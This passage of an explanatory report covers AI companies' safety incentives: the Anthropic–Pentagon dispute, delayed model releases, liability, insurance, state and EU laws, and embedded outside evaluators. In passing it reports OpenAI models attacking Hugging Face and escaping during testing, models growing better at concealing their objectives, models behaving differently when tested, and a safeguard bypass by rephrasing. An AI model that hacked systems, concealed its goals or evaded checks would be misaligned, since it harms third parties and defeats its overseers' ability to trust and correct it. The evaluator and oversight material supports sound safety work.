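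Amodei (2026) explained both restrictions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought weapons that choose and attack targets without a human might one day be essential for national defense, but that current models weren't reliable enough. The refusal was fairly narrow, since Anthropic's terms already let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations.

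#### What Anthropic expected to lose

At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other federal agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26.

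The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The agreement itself was worth at most $100 million a year. That was less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at roughly $14 billion a year in February, according to Particle News. The threatened ban was a much bigger risk. Anthropic later told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was suing over the losses, but even $3 billion would have been about a fifth of its yearly revenue at the February rate.

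#### What it lost and gained

The actual losses seem to have been smaller, partly because a judge blocked most of the measures within a month. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. By June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*).

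The designation also affected other companies. The design software maker Figma had built features for government customers on Claude, and it warned investors that the designation might hurt those sales (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others*, 2026). In October, Anthropic still had to warn its own investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

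Anthropic also gained from the publicity. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the day after the ban, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that daily sign-ups had quadrupled since the start of the year and that active free users had increased by more than 60%. Some of that growth may have come before the dispute, and free users bring in no subscription revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $47 billion by the start of June, so the dispute didn't cripple the company, but it's unclear from the total how much Anthropic would have earned without the dispute.

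#### Would a purely commercial company have refused?

If Anthropic had seen a one-in-three chance that the government would carry out its threat and keep it in force, at a cost of $3 billion, refusing would have cost it an average of $1.1 billion, including a year of the lost contract. To make that back from $20-a-month subscriptions, it would have needed about 4.6 million new subscribers for a year, before the cost of serving them. It seems unlikely that Anthropic refused because it expected to gain that many.

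Keeping Anthropic's staff happy is a more plausible commercial motive, because a wave of resignations might have hurt the company more than a government ban. Even employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

Still, OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted wording that Anthropic had rejected. Like Anthropic, they had staff and reputations to protect, which suggests that a company mainly interested in revenue would probably have signed. The refusal therefore passes all three parts of the test better than any other case here. It shows that Anthropic would risk a large loss to keep control over how a customer used its model. It is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would delay a model while a rival caught up, since its red lines still allowed it to develop Claude and sell it to everyone else.

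#### The court rulings

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the dispute went to two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court in California | Temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's directive and the designation under the first law |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the second law |
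| August 27 | California court | Ruled largely for Anthropic and set aside the first designation |
| September 25 | Washington court | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

The judges gave different accounts of what the government was punishing, which affects how much of Anthropic's loss can be attributed to the refusal itself. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official had written to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. If Lin is right, the public stand that brought in new users was also the main reason for the ban, and Anthropic might have lost little more than the agreement if it had refused quietly.

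The Washington majority found instead that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it rejected an essential contract term. The second law, passed in 2018, defines a supply chain risk more broadly than the first, and the majority held that it doesn't require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this view, refusing the term would have cost Anthropic money even if the company had said nothing publicly. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

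The government had some reason to worry about depending on a supplier with its own views. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of mission-critical technology. The Pentagon also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Anthropic answered that it did not object to that use and could not switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. It had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have addressed much of the worry without a ban.

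On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On November 20, while the request was pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The second designation stands until the court agrees to rehear the case.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says it has red lines against domestic mass surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions about people. It relies largely on technical controls to enforce them. The model runs only in the cloud, which makes it harder to install in a weapon, and OpenAI runs classifiers meant to detect forbidden uses.

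OpenAI's deal could in one respect protect people better than Anthropic's terms, which were only a contractual promise. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it had no direct way to notice a violation. But The Decoder points out that "all lawful purposes" permits a lot, and Amodei's objection was that some mass surveillance is legal. If the Pentagon wanted to do something lawful that OpenAI's classifiers blocked, the two would have to settle the same dispute that the Pentagon had with Anthropic in February. OpenAI also lost some users over the deal, as people posted guides to deleting their ChatGPT accounts.

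Google followed in April with a deal for classified work that permits "any lawful government purpose". xAI already had a classified agreement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). More than 580 Google employees had signed a letter urging the company to refuse.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release the model to the public because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. On June 9, after a nine-week delay, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

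The security reason was probably genuine. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Giving software makers a head start makes sense after such a jump because they need time to write and distribute fixes.

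A shortage of computing power could also explain the delay. Demand was straining Anthropic's supply that spring, and the company was arranging more capacity from Amazon, Google and others. If every chip was already busy, holding Mythos back cost Anthropic only the extra revenue Mythos would have earned over an older model. For example, if a chip earned $10 an hour running the older model and would have earned $12 running Mythos, the delay cost $2 per chip-hour. By June Anthropic had arranged more capacity and had safeguards ready, so the date of the general release fits both explanations.

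Calling a model too dangerous to release is also good advertising, and Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock market listing less than two months later. The restricted release helped it with the government too. The administration had banned the company's products in February, but according to evidence before the California court, Amodei had "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials about Mythos ten days after the announcement.

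These reasons could all be true. The choice of recipients supports the security explanation, since a company that was only short of chips could have raised the price and sold to whoever paid most. But outsiders can't say that Anthropic gave up much revenue without knowing how much Mythos would have earned in those nine weeks.

#### The June shutdown

Anthropic took Fable 5 and its companion model, Mythos 5, offline for all customers three days after launching them. The Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic said it disabled them to ensure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions, and the models returned. Anthropic was legally obliged to comply, so the withdrawal doesn't show whether it would have taken the models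 offline voluntarily.

Media reports traced the order to Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells competing models. Amazon researchers had reportedly found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities from Fable by rephrasing a question, and told the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reveal the same things. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code.

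The shutdown suggests a commercial reason for caution that had little to do with customers. A careful first release may be more profitable if the government can take a flagship product off the market overnight.

### OpenAI's delays

OpenAI's best-documented safety delay came in July 2025, when Altman postponed the company's first openly downloadable language model since GPT-2, saying it needed more safety tests. OpenAI released the model in early August. A developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it, so the extra tests made sense. But the model was free, and a delay of a few weeks cost OpenAI little direct revenue.

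OpenAI reportedly paused a big training run in August 2026 after rating the model "Critical" under its Preparedness Framework. If true, this would be a much larger case of giving up revenue for safety. The report is unconfirmed and deserves caution, especially because it would help OpenAI's reputation after that summer's incidents with its agents.

"Critical" is the framework's highest rating. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with this rating until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's own rule would then have required a pause, but OpenAI also assigns the rating. If the evidence left any room for a lower rating and OpenAI knowingly chose the only one that required it to stop, the decision would still count in its favor.

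The cost would depend on how OpenAI used the chips. If 100,000 chips costing $3 an hour sat idle for 30 days, OpenAI would waste $216 million. If it moved them to another project or used them to serve customers, it would lose much less, and the main drawback would be a later launch. The cost of the delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic announced in November is uncertain for the same reason. A company that wanted credit for a pause could publish how long it lasted, how it used the chips in the meantime and how much the pause delayed the release.

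### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

In June 2026, OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners before offering it more widely. This resembles the Mythos release, except that the government proposed it. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman told staff the Trump administration had asked for the limited release and would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The request came out of talks with two White House offices that were worried about cybersecurity. Stan describes it as the first time the American government had asked an AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

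OpenAI could perhaps have refused, since this was a government request and not an order. But Altman told staff about it on June 24, only twelve days after Anthropic had taken Fable 5 offline, so OpenAI had just seen how a launch could go if the government objected. A company that cared only about revenue might well have accepted a slower launch to avoid a sudden ban. The decision shows that government pressure can slow a release, but it shows very little about how OpenAI would act without that pressure.

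### Google, Meta and xAI

Google has turned down military work more than once. In 2018 it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, after several employees resigned and thousands protested. Google gave up revenue by leaving Maven, but staff opposition meant that continuing would also have hurt the company, so the decision may reflect employee pressure more than managers' values. By 2026, a letter from nearly 600 employees was not enough to stop a classified deal (Fortune, 2026).

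In February 2026, Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported in April, citing Bloomberg. Google had not publicized its withdrawal, so it can't have been hoping for praise, which may make the decision more revealing than a public one. But Google might not have won, and even the whole prize would have been tiny compared with Alphabet's profits.

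Google was also slow to release a chatbot. It had shown its LaMDA model in 2021 but had no public rival to ChatGPT at the end of 2022. CNBC reported at the time that Google executives told staff the company had to move more carefully than a startup because it had more reputation to lose. That is a commercial reason for caution, and it became much weaker once a competitor was succeeding. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

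The best-known examples from Meta and xAI are weaker evidence of companies giving up revenue for safety. In 2023, Meta described a speech-generating model called Voicebox but did not release it because of possible misuse. Voicebox was a research project, so there was little revenue to lose. In January 2026, xAI limited Grok's image tools after people had used them to make sexualized pictures of real women and children. It first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which might have increased its revenue. By the time it blocked such edits, regulators in several countries were already investigating.

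### Sacrifices that companies choose to publicize

Suppose two developers each face 20 decisions a year in which the safer option costs money. One chooses safety 15 times and the other three times. If each announces its three most impressive sacrifices, their public records look the same, so an outsider can't tell which developer is more careful by counting announcements.

Companies also choose when to mention a sacrifice. In his statement refusing the Pentagon's terms, Amodei said that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The figure is Anthropic's own, and he used it to show that the company was patriotic while officials were threatening to call it a security risk. The policy may have been sincere, but it also hindered Chinese competitors from learning from Claude.

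Decisions to put revenue ahead of safety usually become public only through leaks. In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported, based on leaked information, that OpenAI had developed a reliable method of watermarking ChatGPT's text but had not released it. One reason was a survey in which nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI added watermarks and a competitor didn't. OpenAI also gave other reasons, including possible harm to people who write in English as a second language.

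The Pentagon dispute is less open to this objection than most cases, because much of the evidence came out in court and the government set the deadline. Anthropic could choose how to present its refusal, but it couldn't hide what it had been offered or threatened with. Google didn't choose to announce its withdrawal from the drone contest, which makes that case useful for a similar reason.

A fairer record would include the decisions that companies would rather not discuss. Each developer could log each time safety staff asked for a delay or a restriction, what they expected it to cost, and what managers decided. An outsider with access to the log could publish the totals without revealing product plans. For the two developers above, those totals would be 15 out of 20 and 3 out of 20.

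## Can law, insurers and outside evaluators change the incentives?

A developer that chooses safety in only three of 20 costly decisions might choose it more often if the unsafe option cost more. Courts can raise that cost after an accident, while insurers and regulators can raise it beforehand. All three need to know how dangerous a company's models are, but the company holds most of that information. Several developers have now let outside evaluators examine it.

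### Liability

If victims could recover all their losses in court, a company would gain as much as society does from preventing an accident. It would then buy a $10 million safety measure that saves society $50 million on average. In practice, victims recover much less. They have to trace the harm to a particular model, and under ordinary negligence law they must also show that the developer was careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) says that courts tend to judge carelessness by comparing the company with the rest of its industry, so a developer that skips the $10 million measure may look careful enough if its competitors skip it too.

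Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so it has a reason to take any safety measure that costs less than the harm it prevents. Trout has argued that the developer alone should be strictly liable, up to a limit, for a narrow set of AI catastrophes. The limit would make the risk easier to insure, but victims would bear any damage above it.

Even without a legal limit on damages, a company can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it couldn't pay the damages it might owe. Trout examined whether the frontier developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet and Meta could easily have paid, while Anthropic might have gone bankrupt. That no longer applies to Anthropic, which has about $117 billion left after its listing. OpenAI is more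 exposed because of its large losses.

The more a company is worth, the more it can pay in damages. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion, so in theory it could cover up to 14% of the losses from a $10 trillion disaster. But its shares would lose much of their value after such a disaster, and most of the victims' losses would still go uncompensated.

Trout expected this to be the industry's main problem but concluded that it wasn't. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because the race for market share and founders' overconfidence affect them more. A large penalty for accidents doesn't deter a manager who is sure that nothing will go wrong.

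### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could influence such a manager, because the premium is due this year whether or not there is an accident. An insurer can also inspect the company, charge it less for good practices or refuse to cover it. But insurance can make a company less careful, since the insurer will pay for the damage. Economists call this effect moral hazard, and insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh it.

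American nuclear power is an encouraging precedent. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases premiums partly on the results. It covers only one industry and has no competitor for some of the insurance that plants must buy, so it keeps the benefit of making them safer. In a competitive market, a rival could offer the same plants a lower price after the first insurer had paid for the improvements.

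AI developers probably have insurance for most of the small accidents seen so far, such as a chatbot inventing a company policy, though insurers have begun to add AI exclusions to their contracts. Catastrophes are largely uninsured, since standard policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

Trout proposes a law that would require only the few leading developers to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes, with at least $2 billion of cover each. It would bar "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because Google or Microsoft could otherwise pay premiums to itself. Trout expects that ordinary insurers would refuse to offer much more than $500 million. The developers would therefore have to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, unless the government forced insurers to share the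 risk. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for its rivals' accidents, so it would have a financial reason to check that they were careful.

The premium alone might have little effect on a company's decisions. Even at 10% of the cover, which Trout considers close to exorbitant, $2 billion of insurance would cost $200 million a year, about what Anthropic takes in each day. If the insurer halved the price for a company that delayed a risky model by two months, the company would save $100 million but might lose $3 billion in sales. If the law barred uninsured companies from operating, an insurer would have much more influence by refusing cover, because it would then be acting as a licensing agency.

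#### Can insurers measure the risk?

An insurer also needs a rough idea of how likely a claim is. If each new model had a 1% chance of causing a $2 billion claim, the insurer would have to charge $20 million per release to break even. At 0.1%, it would need $2 million. The industry's short record is consistent with either probability, so the insurer can't tell from it which price is right.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied insurance against cyberattacks, doubt that insurers could tell a careful developer from a careless one. Trout largely accepts this but argues that insurers could still charge bigger operations more and require specific precautions. Insurers' record is mixed. In 2017, two major cyberattacks cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims. Insurers did much worse with the September 11 attacks and the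 pandemic lockdowns, which they had barely considered. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research.

Insurers may not have enough money to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its share filing that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity. Companies write such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this isn't a careful forecast, but it is consistent with Trout's figures. All American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion to cover every risk, including hurricanes. Insurance couldn't make a developer pay for all the damage from a very large AI disaster, but it could cover the first few billion dollars and give insurers a reason to look for problems in advance.

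### Safety frameworks as legal duties

Governments can also penalize a company for breaking its safety promises even if no one has been hurt. The following laws make parts of the voluntary safety frameworks mandatory.

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
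| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Test the most capable models; assess and reduce serious risks; secure the models; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

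SB 53 discourages developers from skipping tests that their own frameworks require. But it also gives them a reason to require fewer tests, because the law mostly lets them decide how strict their frameworks are.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a group led by Scott Singer, defends this flexibility, arguing that AI changes so fast that detailed rules could soon be useless, while waiting for certainty could leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose evidence and gives the government some means of checking it. Lawmakers could then use that evidence to write better laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. Illinois has also passed a law of this kind.

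The fines are small relative to these companies' revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes. The maximum European fine would be about $2 billion for Anthropic, or 11 days of revenue, and could exceed $10 billion for Alphabet. A $2 billion fine would not deter a company that expected to lose $3 billion by waiting. The European Commission's power to restrict a model's sale is more serious, since it resembles a regulator's power to shut a nuclear plant.

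Enforcement has barely begun. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it didn't require the safeguards in this case. A company that writes its own rules can therefore benefit from vague wording.

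SB 53 also failed its first big test when it did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, probably because the law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the lack of coverage a mistake. Europe may have a similar gap. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month, but some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers models that escape during testing.

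Both laws deal mainly with finished models, while the summer's incidents happened during development. A California bill called the Assure Act would extend the state's rules to development and to more companies, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

### Safety claims as statements to customers and investors

A company can face legal action for misleading people about whether it keeps its voluntary promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices without an AI-specific law. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios reported that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is looking into safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and has not accused either company of breaking the law.

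The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It can obtain an order that binds the company for years and then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012. Seven years later, it paid $5 billion for violating the order, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year.

#### California's suit against OpenAI

In mid-November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company over the summer's hacking incidents. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Bonta blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by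 answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The suit argues that OpenAI made deceptive claims about safety and created a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with rights that the whole community shares, and states have used the idea against makers of lead paint and opioids. A nuisance claim doesn't depend on anyone having bought a product, so it can cover harm to people who aren't customers, whose interests the market leaves out. In the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta objects to the public bearing the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

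Deception can also cost far more than a violation of SB 53. California's unfair competition law allows the state to seek up to $2,500 per violation, and a court may count each person misled as a separate violation. Misleading a million people could then cost up to $2.5 billion, although judges have wide discretion to set a lower figure.

Public Citizen and other nonprofits are trying to use the same law to stop the development of the most advanced models. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on November 12, according to Claims Journal, citing company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property, which will be difficult when the catastrophe hasn't happened. The case could also discourage other executives from voicing such worries, because lawyers might use their warnings as evidence.

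#### What a prospectus can enforce

Anthropic's listing gave investors a stronger right to sue. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement was materially false or left out something important. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them, and they can recover the fall in the share price, up to what they paid. Anthropic and its existing shareholders raised $81.3 billion, so the company has a great deal at stake. If it had kept a serious test failure out of its filing and the shares fell when the failure became public, investors would have a good case.

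The law rewards a company for disclosing a danger, even if the company does nothing to reduce it. Anthropic spent about 94 pages of its filing on risks, by Nolan's count. It told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". An investor who bought shares after reading this would find it hard to claim later that the company had not disclosed these risks.

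Amodei's listing-day promise not to bend to business pressure is harder to enforce. He made it outside the filing, so investors would normally have to prove intent to deceive, and courts often dismiss such general statements as too vague to rely on.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Regulators, insurers and courts can act only on dangers they know about. Until recently, outside testers usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier. Apollo adds that a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Evaluators therefore need to see the training, the company's own use of its models and the precautions around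 them.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both brought evaluators into their offices, on different terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Company's control over publication | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

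Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). METR may also tell readers when Anthropic has removed something important, as METR did in its November assessment. Apollo Research obtained a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo will look for signs that models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check whether OpenAI's tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

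OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also names METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of all four but points out that the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic by giving evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI instead says it is meeting its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but worries that the company is retreating from the stronger promise. However, OpenAI may be using the short pilots to prepare for fuller access.

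#### How independent can a guest be?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and rules out evaluators who own Anthropic shares. It also names the consulting firm Accenture as one of the company's evaluators. Unlike the evaluator METR, Accenture has a business helping other companies adopt Claude, through a partnership with Anthropic that began in December 2025. It therefore has money at stake in Anthropic's success even if it owns no shares.

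An evaluator with no financial interest still depends on being invited back. It can do little research on frontier models without access, and it knows that a harsh report may make the next company less willing to grant it. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report was quite critical, and Anthropic still gave it more access, which is a good sign. But Anthropic has not yet had to decide whether to renew an agreement with an evaluator whose findings had stopped a profitable launch.

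Evidence from pollution control suggests that who chooses and pays an auditor matters a lot. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. In a two-year experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met pollution limits, and the factories then polluted less. Smoke readings are much easier to recheck than judgments about a model's motives, so AI evaluators might need even more protection from commercial pressure.

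The Assure Act would require major AI companies to admit outside auditors. A company then couldn't threaten to stop the audits, though it might still influence its auditor if it could choose among several.

Independent evaluators also need someone to act on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. None of the autumn agreements is known to let an evaluator stop a launch. A published warning could still change a company's financial incentives indirectly, because an insurer might raise the company's premium and a plaintiff could use the warning to show that the company knew of the danger.

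### What companies ask of lawmakers

The companies that these laws restrain also help to write them. California's governor vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it. SB 53 is narrower. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened it further and that legislators gave up provisions on safety and liability.

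AI companies, executives and investors then put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own committees, and the New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on state races. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million, about half a day's revenue, to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

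Political spending against a safety law can cost a company less than complying with it. Suppose a proposed law would force a company to delay one model at a cost of $3 billion. Spending $125 million to oppose the law would save the company money on average if it lowered the law's chance of passing by just over four percentage points.

#### Sincere, or meant to burden rivals?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. Amodei answered that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it could hardly be aimed at startups.

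In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough and that the government should regulate frontier models somewhat as it regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's legislative plans.

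Such rules would help Anthropic even if Amodei is sincere. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but 10% of the revenue of a developer that earned $500 million. A power to reverse releases would also be hardest on developers such as Meta that have let people download their models.

On the other hand, Amodei was asking for a power that the government could use against Anthropic, months after it had banned the company's products from federal agencies. Although he also asked for protection against political favoritism, a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would probably have chosen a less risky way to do it.

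A cautious company and a cynical market leader could want almost the same law, which makes their motives hard to tell apart. Both want the law to bind their rivals, but the cautious company wants to be careful without falling behind, while the market leader wants to stop rivals from catching up. The details of a proposal are better evidence of motive than speeches about it. A leader trying to protect its position would resist exemptions for small developers, prefer tests that its own models already pass, and have no reason to want an auditor it can't choose.

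OpenAI's reasons for changing its position are similarly unclear. In August 2026, after its own models had attacked Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The incident may have changed its leaders' minds. They may also have expected stricter rules and asked for them to gain more say in the wording.

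Companies also gain influence by hiring people who understand the rules. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer went to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires. Developers can pay far more than a state agency can, so the agency may struggle to keep the experts it needs to check what the companies tell it.
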